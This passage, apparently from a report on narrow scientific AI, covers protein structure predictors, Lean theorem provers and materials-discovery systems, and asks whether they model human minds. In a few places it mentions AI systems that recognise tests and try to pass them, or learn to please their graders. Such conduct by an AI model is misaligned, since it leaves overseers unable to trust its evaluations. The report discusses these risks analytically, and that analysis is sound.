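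This also makes spot checks more informative. If a laboratory measures a random sample of high-confidence predictions, the error rate in the sample is a fair guide to the rest, since there is no reason to expect AlphaFold 2 to do better on the proteins that someone will check. That inference would be risky with a system that could recognize a test and wanted to pass it. In 2024, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with measurements for about 100 structures. According to Hill and Stein, they found that around 10 percent of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. Such errors can matter to a chemist designing a drug to fit a particular pocket.

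### AlphaFold 3 and protein language models

AlphaFold 2 deals only with proteins, but proteins in a cell constantly attach to other things. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. It relies less on related sequences than AlphaFold 2 does. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* explains that a simpler module, the Pairformer, replaces AlphaFold 2's Evoformer.

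The other big change in AlphaFold 3 is that it produces coordinates by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The earlier method of moving amino acids as rigid pieces does not work for a drug molecule, which has no amino acids. In training, the network receives measured structures whose atoms have been randomly displaced and learns to put the atoms back. To make a prediction, it starts from a random cloud of atoms and moves them in steps until they settle into a structure. Unlike an image generator, it learns from the positions of atoms rather than from pictures that people made and captioned.

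ESMFold2 differs more in where it gets its information about evolution. Biohub, a research institute founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, released it in May 2026. It builds on ESMC, a "protein language model" that learned to predict amino acids in about 2.8 billion protein sequences and used no human text. AlphaFold 2 searches for related sequences every time, but ESMC learned many of the same evolutionary patterns during training, so ESMFold2 can usually work from a single sequence. A diffusion network then turns ESMC's output into a structure. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* (2026), skipping the search makes ESMFold2 about ten times faster, though users can still add related sequences for difficult proteins.

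The same systems can help design new proteins. A designer can search for a sequence that the model predicts will fold into a shape that binds a chosen target. Biohub did this with ESMFold2 for five targets in cancer and immunology, then made the designs in the laboratory. Between 36 and 88 percent of the small binding proteins attached, depending on the target, as did 15 to 29 percent of the antibody-based designs. Other design models write sequences directly. ProGen, for example, takes tags that specify what kind of protein the user wants, according to *A survey on large language models in biology and chemistry*. General-purpose models can now design proteins too. Since ESMFold2 cannot judge why somebody wants a protein, Biohub's free online platform blocks keywords and sequences linked to controlled pathogens and toxins. Biohub also lets anyone download the model itself, without those filters.

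### Accuracy and usefulness

The best evidence of AlphaFold 2's accuracy comes from CASP, a contest that has run every two years since 1994. The organizers collect structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published and give contestants only the sequences, so no one can tune a program to the answers. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their correct positions, and assessors regard a score of 90 as being as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8.

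Biologists can look up predicted structures for most known proteins instead of running the program themselves. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million free predictions, and a September 2026 update added thousands of protein complexes from viruses that infect people. Biohub's atlas has 1.1 billion predicted structures, mostly of proteins that scientists know little about.

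It is harder to tell how much this has helped science. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), the independent Innovation Growth Lab analysis mentioned earlier, traced citations from three central AlphaFold 2 papers through 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. It compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, and with those who had taken up other recent breakthroughs, some of which used AI. To make the comparison fairer, it matched researchers with similar earlier careers.

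Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent above the baseline, a larger difference than for the other breakthroughs. Their structures were also less like those already known, although these measurements were less precise. They published only 2.5 percent more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers' work as a whole showed no such increase.

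Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that these are associations. Laboratories with more money or ambition may have adopted AlphaFold 2 first, and a citation is only a rough indicator that somebody used it. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method and report.

Hill and Stein found that the number of experimental structures across the field barely changed after AlphaFold 2's release. This makes it less likely that AlphaFold 2 caused all of the 45 percent difference, but it doesn't rule out a real effect. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 make up 16 percent of the Innovation Growth Lab's structural biology sample. If their authors accounted for a similar share of structures, a 45 percent gain would add only about 7 percent to the total, which would be easy to miss.

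AlphaFold 2 changed how researchers determine protein structures by experiment. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out its structure from the resulting pattern, usually starting from a similar structure already solved. When a protein had no known relative, just under half of teams could work this way before AlphaFold 2. Afterward the share rose by 21 percentage points, because a predicted structure could serve as the starting point.

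Hill and Stein also compared proteins that already had a measured structure with proteins that had none, for which AlphaFold's predictions provided much more new information. After the release, the number of research papers on the second group rose by about 23 percent relative to the first. Early drug tests showed no such rise, though the data are noisy. The neglected proteins may matter less for disease, or drug developers may be waiting for biologists to work out what these proteins do.

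### Where the predictions run out

AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the public archive, which is usually a protein's default shape. But many proteins bend or open up as they work. A researcher may want to know a protein's shape when a drug is attached or when its surroundings become more acidic, and an experimenter can set up those conditions. AlphaFold 2 also does poorly on chains that get their shape mostly from contact with different chains.

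AlphaFold 3 can predict where a drug sits on a protein, but that position does not show how tightly the drug binds, and drug designers need to know both. AlphaFold 3 also tends to be less accurate on complexes unlike those in its training data. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google DeepMind spun off, acknowledged both problems in February 2026 when it announced its own drug-design system, IsoDDE.

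The company reports that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules, those least like the training data. On 334 difficult antibody-target pairs, it produced high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an open model. The company also reports that IsoDDE predicts binding strength more accurately than the best physics simulations, at a fraction of the cost. If these results carry over to real drug projects, some of AlphaFold 3's limits were specific to that model and may not apply to narrow systems in general.

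ESMFold2 may also struggle with unfamiliar proteins. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) quotes several outside scientists who were impressed by the model. But Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist whose team found the first ESMFold weak on unusual proteins, wondered how the new one would do on them, since they make up much of Biohub's atlas.

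### The archive behind the predictions

All of these systems depend on the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists have deposited their results since the 1970s. Measuring a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. At that price, the roughly 150,000 unique structures available when AlphaFold 2 came out would have cost about $15 billion, yet they covered less than 0.1 percent of known proteins. Experiments had determined the positions of only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

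The archive supplied the correct answers for training and the confidence score, and the same laboratories supplied the unpublished structures for CASP. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) credits AlphaFold to decades of experimental work as well as to its machine learning. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that this kind of AI can unlock progress when a bottleneck problem is clearly defined and has plenty of existing data. Few sciences have spent fifty years building a public archive of answers to one well-defined question, so protein folding may have been an unusually good case for a narrow system.

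### The four questions

The first three questions have the same clear answers for AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 as for AlphaFold 2. The training data include human proteins, which provide evidence about bodies but not about what anyone thinks. ESMC's reward for filling in missing amino acids doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs either.

The task also does not involve predicting an agent's behavior, even where the biology looks like deception. One of Biohub's five targets was PD-L1, a protein that some cancer cells use to keep the immune system from attacking them. In laboratory tests, the designed proteins blocked PD-L1 and restored the immune cells' signaling. ESMFold2 needed only the shape of PD-L1 for this, not a model of what a cancer cell is "trying" to do.

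A predictor's output can also become training data for later predictors. AlphaFold 2 trained partly on an earlier version's predictions, and predictions now also enter the training data through laboratory work. By early 2024, when Hill and Stein's data end, more than half of the new X-ray structures of proteins without a close known relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, among those that reported their starting point. Those structures go into the Protein Data Bank, which future predictors will train on. If a mistake in a prediction survived the experiment, a later system could train on it as if it were correct. The X-ray data should expose most such mistakes, but developers still have a reason to track which structures began as predictions.

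### What researchers have found inside

The training data suggest that these networks have no model of other minds, but looking inside them is a more direct check. Jumper and colleagues attached a separate structure module to each of the 48 Evoformer blocks, which gave them 192 snapshots of a prediction as it developed over four passes. The right shape for one protein appeared within the first few blocks, while for a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging pieces through almost its full depth. This is a kind of search, but only through the possible shapes of one protein chain.

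Later studies use sparse autoencoders. A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first one's activity with many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then check what activates each feature. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to ESM-2, a predecessor of ESMC, and found features for the sites where enzymes catalyze reactions, for zinc-binding regions and for the sulfur bonds that hold some proteins together.

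AlphaFold-style models are harder to study because much of their information is in the pair table. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) found a way to include the table in their analysis and tested the method on Boltz-2. One feature picked out the active sites of protein-cutting enzymes, including the HIV enzyme that several drugs block. Of the biological labels they tested, 29 percent had a feature that matched reasonably well, compared with 0.8 percent for single units in ESM-2. Many of the features that best predicted binding strength responded to the small molecules, but the researchers could not say what those features represent because few labels exist for them.

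The largest inventory, in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes 16,384 features of ESMC, each with a label written by GPT-5, a general-purpose model. The paper names eleven categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, which are all biochemical and cover 16,113 of the features. The features also carry information about enzyme type. A simple classifier given only a list of a protein's most active features picked the right type out of 161 in 79 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for one given only short stretches of sequence.

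None of these studies looked for anything social, and apparently no published study has. The ESMC inventory cannot show whether social features exist, because GPT-5 labeled features by matching them to known biology in protein databases. A feature that tracked something else would probably have received a biological or vague label anyway. The stronger reason to expect no model of minds is still that the training data contain nothing to build one from.

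Researchers could test whether ESMC's features contain a trace of which proteins biologists find interesting by checking whether they predict the number of papers written about a protein. A positive result would need careful interpretation, because heavily studied proteins also tend to differ biologically from neglected ones, and a network could detect that difference without representing anything about biologists.

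## Theorem provers

A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Its verifier is stricter than AlphaFold's, because a proof either follows the rules of logic or doesn't, and a small program can check which. Mathematics is therefore a promising field for AI that does not model other minds, since a proof can be verified without convincing anyone. But most of today's strong provers began as language models trained on a great deal of human writing, whereas AlphaFold was trained only on protein data.

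### How Lean checks a proof

Most recent provers write their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Mathematicians can state theorems in Lean precisely enough for a computer to check the proofs. Its standard library, Mathlib, contains more than 255,000 theorems.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) introduces Lean with a theorem about two natural numbers, a and b: if b = 0, then a − b = a. Lean first displays a goal, which consists of the equation to prove and the facts available for proving it, here b = 0. The user or an AI then gives an instruction called a tactic, which either finishes the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. For instance, substituting 0 for b leaves the goal a − 0 = a. The proof state is the list of open goals, and the proof is complete when the list is empty.

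Lean represents each goal as a hole in a larger expression, and tactics fill the holes. Once no holes remain, Lean passes the whole expression to its kernel, a small program that checks it against Lean's basic logical rules. Tactics can be long, complicated programs with bugs, but a bug in a tactic should not produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks the finished proof without relying on the tactic. Anyone who uses a Lean proof needs to trust the kernel but not the AI that wrote the proof. This protection works only if the surrounding software runs the kernel, and NanoProof at first relied on a tool that did not.

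Kripner and Straka's prover, also called NanoProof, found a proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for every complex number x, where i is the square root of −1. After some tidying, it has three lines:

| Line | What Lean does | Goal afterward |
|---|---|---|
| `rw [← sub_eq_zero]` | Moves everything to one side | x² + 49 − (x + 7i)(x − 7i) = 0 |
| `ring_nf` | Multiplies out the brackets and collects terms | 49 + 49i² = 0 |
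| `norm_num` | Does the arithmetic, using i² = −1 | None |

The first line uses the library theorem that a − b = 0 exactly when a = b. The arrow makes Lean apply it from right to left. In the second line, the product of the brackets is x² − 49i², so the x² terms cancel. The third line reduces the goal to 49 − 49 = 0, which is true, and the kernel can then check the result.

NanoProof's original 30-line proof was valid, but a human referee would have disliked it. It repeatedly rearranged the same terms and at one point used rules about sines and cosines, which have nothing to do with the problem. A separate routine then removed every line the proof didn't need.

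### Learning from the checker

Kripner and Straka published all of NanoProof's data and code, so outsiders can follow how it learns. Given a proof state, its single neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take.

The search begins with the theorem. The network suggests six tactics, Lean tries them, and the program discards any that cause errors. Each of the others leads to a new proof state, and the program concentrates on the states that look closest to a finished proof. Sometimes a tactic splits a goal into several. A proof by induction, for example, has one goal for the first number and another for the step from each number to the next. The program has to prove both but can work on them separately. When an approach stops making progress, the program goes back to an earlier state and tries something else.

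After a successful search, the program saves the steps and trains the network on them, which makes it more likely to suggest similar steps. The improved network can prove theorems that the old one could not, and those proofs become training data too. Shorter proofs earn higher scores. The program mostly picks theorems that the network proves some of the time, because the network learns little from theorems it always or never proves.

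*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) divides earlier provers into those that check their work in Lean after every tactic and those that write a whole proof first. Its own prover falls between the two and submits one lemma, or intermediate result, to Lean at a time.

A prover that writes whole proofs can learn by comparing its attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes 32 proofs of each theorem during training and gets a reward of 1 for each one that Lean accepts and 0 for the rest. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

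advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of the 32 proof attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each success then has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 32 fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing. Its developers therefore chose theorems that were hard but possible for it to prove.

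One drawback of rewarding only complete proofs is that a proof with nine good steps and one bad one earns the same zero as nonsense. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives partial credit instead. Lean reports where the first error occurs, so the method can treat the steps before the error more favorably than the steps after it. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised one prover's success rate from 56.7 to 59.2 percent on MiniF2F, a benchmark of mostly high-school competition problems. It made no difference on a set of undergraduate textbook problems.

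The gains are small, but the method is relevant to Rohin Shah's objection that developers who avoid human models must give up feedback on an AI's reasoning. Lean can give feedback on every step without revealing anything about a human grader. However, it checks only whether a step is logically valid, and Shah also wanted overseers to catch bad habits of thought.

### Many attempts at one theorem

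A prover does not have to succeed often. If it has probability p of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a prover has a 2 percent chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt (p = 0.02), its chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts (k = 100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent.

This strategy needs a checker that can pick out the correct attempt. If Lean were replaced with a judge that accepts every correct proof but also 1 percent of wrong ones, and about two in 100 attempts were correct, the judge would accept those two and, on average, one wrong one. About a third of the accepted proofs would then be wrong, and a prover trained on them would also learn to make the errors the judge misses.

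In practice, success rises more slowly than the formula might suggest. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, report these results for their largest model on the 244 test problems in MiniF2F:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% |
| 32 | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 88.9% |

Some problems are easy for the model and others nearly hopeless, so its 61.9 percent success rate per attempt is only an average. If it had that chance on every problem, five attempts would be enough to solve 99 percent of them. After 8,192 attempts, it had still not solved 27 problems, and its chance on a typical one of those is probably below 0.04 percent per attempt. For such problems, developers need a better prover or a way to make the problem smaller.

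### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2, from Google DeepMind, solves geometry problems in its own simple language instead of Lean. Its core is a symbolic engine, a conventional program that applies fixed geometric rules to the known facts until it can derive no more facts. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The engine alone solved 16 of them.

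Most of the remaining problems require a point or line that is not in the original diagram, and the rules do not specify which one to add. A language model suggests additions, and the engine tries again with each. Several searches run at once and share the facts they prove. On a problem from the 2024 olympiad, the model suggested a point E that forms a right angle with two corners of the triangle. Adding E created pairs of similar triangles, and the system finished the proof in 19 seconds. With the language model's help, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems, slightly more than the 40.9 that Chervonyi and colleagues give for an average gold medalist.

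The language model learned from about 300 million computer-generated theorems. A program draws random diagrams, and the engine derives every fact it can from each one. The program then works backward from a fact to find which parts of the diagram its proof needs. If the proof needs a point that the theorem does not mention, that point gives the model a training example of a useful addition. Chervonyi and colleagues avoided using human problems even as starting points, partly to keep the test problems out of the training data.

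The language model may contribute less than these results suggest. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a solver that chooses its extra points by rules of thumb and solves 28 of 30 olympiad problems. Even when it added points at random, it solved 25, as many as the first AlphaGeometry did. Much of olympiad geometry seems to need only a fast engine and many tries.

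### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which handles other areas of mathematics and works in Lean. It combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, a learning method previously used to master chess and Go. NanoProof's search closely follows AlphaProof's.

AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written, so Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and each proof it found helped train it for harder problems.

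For the 2024 olympiad, people translated the six problems by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The comparison with students is loose because students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems.

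AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, proved the ones it could and trained on those proofs until it could solve the original. According to Kripner and Straka's summary of the published figures, this training took 500 TPU-days per problem, where a TPU-day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips. The main training before the contest, in which AlphaProof learned to prove theorems, had taken 80,000 TPU-days, and the general-purpose model had used another 100,000 to translate the training problems.

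### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

AlphaProof searches for a proof step by step, whereas DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned how to plan one from a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 work through a theorem in ordinary language and then write an outline in Lean. To prove that n(n + 1) is even, for example, the outline might first state that either n or n + 1 is even, and then that any product with an even factor is even. Each claim in the outline ends with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof.

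A much smaller model then tries to prove the claims one at a time, and it can use earlier claims to prove later ones. Once it has proved them all, a program combines the pieces into a full proof.

The formula for repeated attempts shows why this helps. Suppose, in an invented example, that a proof has four parts and the model has a 20 percent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is 0.2^4, or 0.16 percent, so 128 attempts have about a 19 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof. If it instead makes 32 attempts at each part, the total is still 128, but its chance of proving all four parts is more than 99 percent. This calculation assumes that the outline is correct, because no number of attempts can prove a false claim.

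Ren and colleagues collected hundreds of hard theorems that the small model could prove only in pieces. They paired each complete proof with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, then trained a single large model on these pairs and many simpler proofs so that it could produce both the reasoning and the proof. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage with rewards of 0 and 1.

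The large model did only slightly better than the two models used to train it. It solved 91.0 percent of the MiniF2F problems that Ren and colleagues used during development, while DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover had together solved 90.2 percent. In April 2025, its developers reported that the large model could also solve 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from a difficult contest for American and Canadian undergraduates.

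### Provers in 2026

AI systems have since become much better at PutnamBench. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (July 2026) describes a free specialized prover that solves 587 of the benchmark's 672 problems for about $4 each. The prover also solves every problem in MiniF2F.

Leanstral learned in two settings. In one, it submitted a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. In the other, it edited files, ran commands and built up the lemmas it needed. With up to eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 PutnamBench problems when each attempt could use 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text), 493 with one million and 587 with four million.

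By late August, a more expensive system, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, had solved all 672 problems in the benchmark, at an average of about six hours and $74 each. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several other systems with perfect scores by the end of September, including one that uses DeepSeek V4, a general-purpose model. Lean's public leaderboard now ranks provers on harder problems, and Axiom Prover leads it with 264 solved.

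Provers' high scores on old contest problems may partly reflect familiarity with them. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewrote the MiniF2F test problems, for example by generalizing them or changing the numbers, and every prover they tested did worse. Goedel-Prover-V2, one of the strongest openly available provers at the time, lost 4.5 percentage points. The provers still solved most of the altered problems, so memory cannot explain most of their success.

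### Translating problems into Lean

Lean can check a proof only after someone has stated the theorem in Lean. Some translations are almost mechanical, but others require the translator to rephrase the problem or decide what an ambiguous sentence means, and small choices can matter a great deal.

The statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true in ordinary arithmetic. But if the translator declares a and b to be natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 and the statement is false. Other translation mistakes can make a theorem trivially easy to prove, and the kernel would then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

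Translation mistakes do less harm in training than in a contest. AlphaProof could learn from Gemini's translations even when they changed a problem's meaning, because Lean can check a proof of the altered problem as well as any other proof. At the olympiad, a mistranslation could have made AlphaProof lose points.

Chervonyi and colleagues also had Gemini translate olympiad geometry. They gave it a few dozen examples, asked for five translations of each problem and had it combine them. This worked for 33 of 44 problems. Leang and colleagues check translations by having a model turn each Lean statement back into ordinary language, and they discard the statement if the result doesn't match the original. Even well-known benchmarks need repairs. Ren and colleagues started from a corrected edition of MiniF2F and had to revise three more statements.

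Translating a problem into formal language requires working out what its writer meant. That takes some understanding of people, but far less than predicting what an overseer will notice. Gemini and the people who translated the contest problems did this work for AlphaProof. General-purpose models also help create training problems. Leang and colleagues, for example, used two such models to write simpler versions of problems that earlier tools had failed on.

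### What the provers know about people

The four questions from the start have similar answers for all of these systems, except for the one about training data:

| System | Do the training data record people's thoughts or behavior? | Does reward depend on what a person believes? | Does the task require predicting an agent? | Does training reward influence over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | No, for the models trained from scratch | No | No | No |
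| AlphaProof | Google DeepMind's announcement does not specify | No | No | No, beyond the current proof |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Yes | No | No | No, beyond the current proof |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Almost certainly | No | Not for proving theorems | Only within one long task |
| NanoProof | Probably a little | No | No | No, beyond the current proof |

AlphaGeometry 2 is the only one of the five that includes models clearly narrow in knowledge. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement describes its language model as trained from scratch. The later version combines several models, some of which started from a Gemini model trained on mathematical text. Chervonyi and colleagues found that a pretrained model with 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did no better on the olympiad problems than one of the same size trained only on synthetic geometry. But the pretrained model produced slightly different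 points, so the complete system benefited from using both.

That is good evidence that a geometry solver needs no knowledge of people, but weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics. AlphaGeometry's language has a small vocabulary for points, lines, angles and distances, and it cannot express inequalities. A prover that works in Lean has to handle a library of more than 124,000 definitions, and earlier training on text may help much more there.

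DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is narrow only in use, because it started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters. Even when Ren and colleagues set their large prover to write proofs without explanation, it often added short comments in ordinary language. Lean ignores comments, so making them persuasive would not have increased the model's reward.

Leanstral also has a narrow use but comes from a family of general models. According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, it belongs to the Mistral Small 4 family and accepts images as well as text. Pythagoras-Prover builds on Qwen, another family of general models.

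AlphaProof is harder to classify. Its base model was pretrained, but possibly on very little text. Kripner and Straka list only 10 TPU-days for its base training, which by their conversion figures is about a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain the small Qwen model behind another prover. If AlphaProof's pretraining was that limited, it got most of its ability from practice in Lean. But the amount of computation does not show what kind of text the model learned from, and even a small collection can contain a good deal about people.

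NanoProof is the Lean prover that comes closest to having narrow knowledge. Kripner and Straka trained it from scratch on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. They then had it practice on about 97,000 problems that other software had translated into Lean. Text about mathematics can still include teachers' explanations and word problems about people, but it contains far less about human life than a general collection of text does.

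It proved 50.8 percent of the MiniF2F test problems, far below Leanstral's perfect score, and it cannot yet solve olympiad or Putnam problems. But Kripner and Straka estimate that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used more than 20,000 times as much computing power, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the models' training text. They consider it an open question whether small provers that rely on search could compete with large language models given the same computing budget.

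All the Lean provers use the same verifier, which checks proofs without using judgment. Other parts of a system may get feedback from other sources. *Seed-Prover 1.5*, for instance, uses a rubric, or list of grading criteria, to train the model that turns informal proofs into Lean outlines. Applying a rubric takes judgment, so that model could learn what its grader tends to score highly, even though Lean still has to accept the final proof.

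Leanstral can work on one task for millions of tokens, so training can reward early actions whose benefits come much later. In one case it used 2.7 million tokens to prove that a standard way of storing data stays fast as the amount of data grows. The training period that Carlsmith recommends examining is therefore much longer for Leanstral than for AlphaFold, which makes a single prediction. The task still ends with a check of fixed theorems, and influencing people would not help to prove them. However, Leanstral can edit files and run commands, so it has more ways to affect its surroundings than AlphaFold has.

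One use of Leanstral does require some understanding of people. Mistral AI built a tool that looks for bugs in software by translating programs into Lean. Leanstral reads each program, infers what its author intended and writes properties the program should have. It then tries to prove each property, and if it fails, it tries to prove that the property is false.

In 57 software projects, the tool flagged 47 violated properties, but only 11 pointed to real bugs. Five of those bugs were new, including one that crashed a program or silently corrupted its data when it received the largest possible number. A program's author may never have intended some of the other 36 properties to hold, and Lean cannot check that.

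## Materials-discovery systems

A materials-discovery system looks for solid compounds that nobody has made, in the hope that some will be useful in batteries, magnets or computer chips. No program can verify that a crystal will form the way Lean can verify a proof, so developers use calculated energies to search for candidates and X-ray measurements to check the few that laboratories try to make. Chemists have disputed what these checks showed for the three best-known systems, GNoME, MatterGen and A-Lab.

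### Energy above the hull

A compound tends to break down if its atoms would have less energy in some other arrangement. Researchers test for this by comparing the compound's energy with that of mixtures of other substances that contain the same elements in the same proportions.

Take an invented example in which the pure elements A and B have an energy of 0, and a known compound AB has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Somebody proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with half the atoms in each. The energy of that mixture is

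0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1.0) = −0.5 eV per atom.

On a graph of energy against the share of B, this point lies on the straight line from A to AB. The lowest lines of this kind form the convex hull. An A₃B crystal with an energy of −0.45 is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull, so it tends to decompose into A and AB. A crystal with an energy of −0.55 would be stable and become part of the hull.

Adding the A₃B crystal would lower the hull for other compounds too. Suppose A₇B has an energy of −0.26. The line from A to AB passes through −0.25 at that composition, so A₇B is below the line and looks stable. Once the A₃B crystal, at −0.55, is added to the hull, the line from A to A₃B passes through −0.275, and A₇B is 0.015 above it. "Stable" therefore means stable relative to the compounds calculated so far.

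A compound above the hull can still be useful if it decomposes slowly enough. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) deals with one form of hafnium oxide. A voltage can reverse this form's electric polarization, which makes it interesting for computer chips. It typically lies about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form, the same distance as the failed A₃B crystal.

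The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method. Those in the large databases are calculated for perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, and these idealized conditions matter greatly in the disputes.

### GNoME

Density functional theory (DFT) calculations take too much computing to run on every conceivable crystal, so Google DeepMind's GNoME uses neural networks to pick the candidates worth calculating. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) describes how GNoME works.

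GNoME starts with known crystals and replaces some or all of the atoms of one element with atoms of another. This produced more than a billion candidates. A second method starts from chemical formulas alone and tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms for each promising one.

Ten graph networks then estimate each crystal's energy. Each network treats every atom as a node and links it to the atoms within 4 ångströms. Linked nodes exchange information, usually three times, so that each node reflects its surroundings, and the network computes a total energy from the result. Candidates that seem to lie on the hull or slightly above it go on to DFT, which gives a more accurate energy.

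The DFT results also serve as training data for the next set of networks. The first networks learned from about 69,000 materials in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. Over six rounds, the networks' average error fell from 0.021 to 0.011 eV per atom. At the start, DFT confirmed fewer than 6 percent of the crystals the networks picked as stable, and by the end it confirmed more than 80 percent.

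Merchant and colleagues used GNoME to find 2.2 million structures below the earlier convex hull, the energy boundary used to judge whether a material is stable against decomposing into others. Many of these structures were unstable relative to others in the set, which left 381,000 on the updated hull. The new structures also displaced at least 5,000 materials previously considered stable.

The paper reports no syntheses of its own, but other researchers had independently made crystals matching 736 of the structures. This shows that GNoME can find real crystals, but not what share of the list is real, since nobody has tried to make most of the others.

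### MatterGen

GNoME produces a catalog for scientists to search, whereas Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with a property the user requests. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes MatterGen, a diffusion model like the part of AlphaFold 3 that produces coordinates.

A crystal is a small box of atoms that repeats in every direction, so MatterGen generates the shape of the box, the positions of the atoms and the element of each one. During training, a program gradually shifts the atoms until they could be anywhere in the box, distorts the box toward a cube of average density and hides the elements. The network learns to reverse these changes, which lets it turn a random box into a plausible crystal. It learned from 607,683 structures with up to 20 atoms per box.

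Further training on crystals with a known property lets users set a target value for that property. Zeni and colleagues needed only 5,000 labeled examples to do this for bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. With a budget of 180 DFT property calculations, MatterGen found 106 new structures with a very high bulk modulus, while a search through existing candidates found 40.

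Zeni and colleagues use a generous definition of "stable": anything up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The A₃B crystal at −0.45 would pass. Of 1,024 structures that MatterGen generated without a target, 75 percent passed against the largest reference set, but only 3 percent were below the hull.

For a laboratory test, the team generated 8,192 candidates for each of four bulk modulus targets. Filters for novelty, stability and other criteria left 75 in total. Experts chose four to make, but only one synthesis succeeded, producing the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. Its target bulk modulus was 200 gigapascals. Zeni and colleagues report a result within 20 percent of the target, based on the highest of four measurements, 169 gigapascals. Their overall figure of 158 is 21 percent too low. They prefer the highest measurement because the powder sample probably had gaps, which would make the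 material seem softer.

### A-Lab

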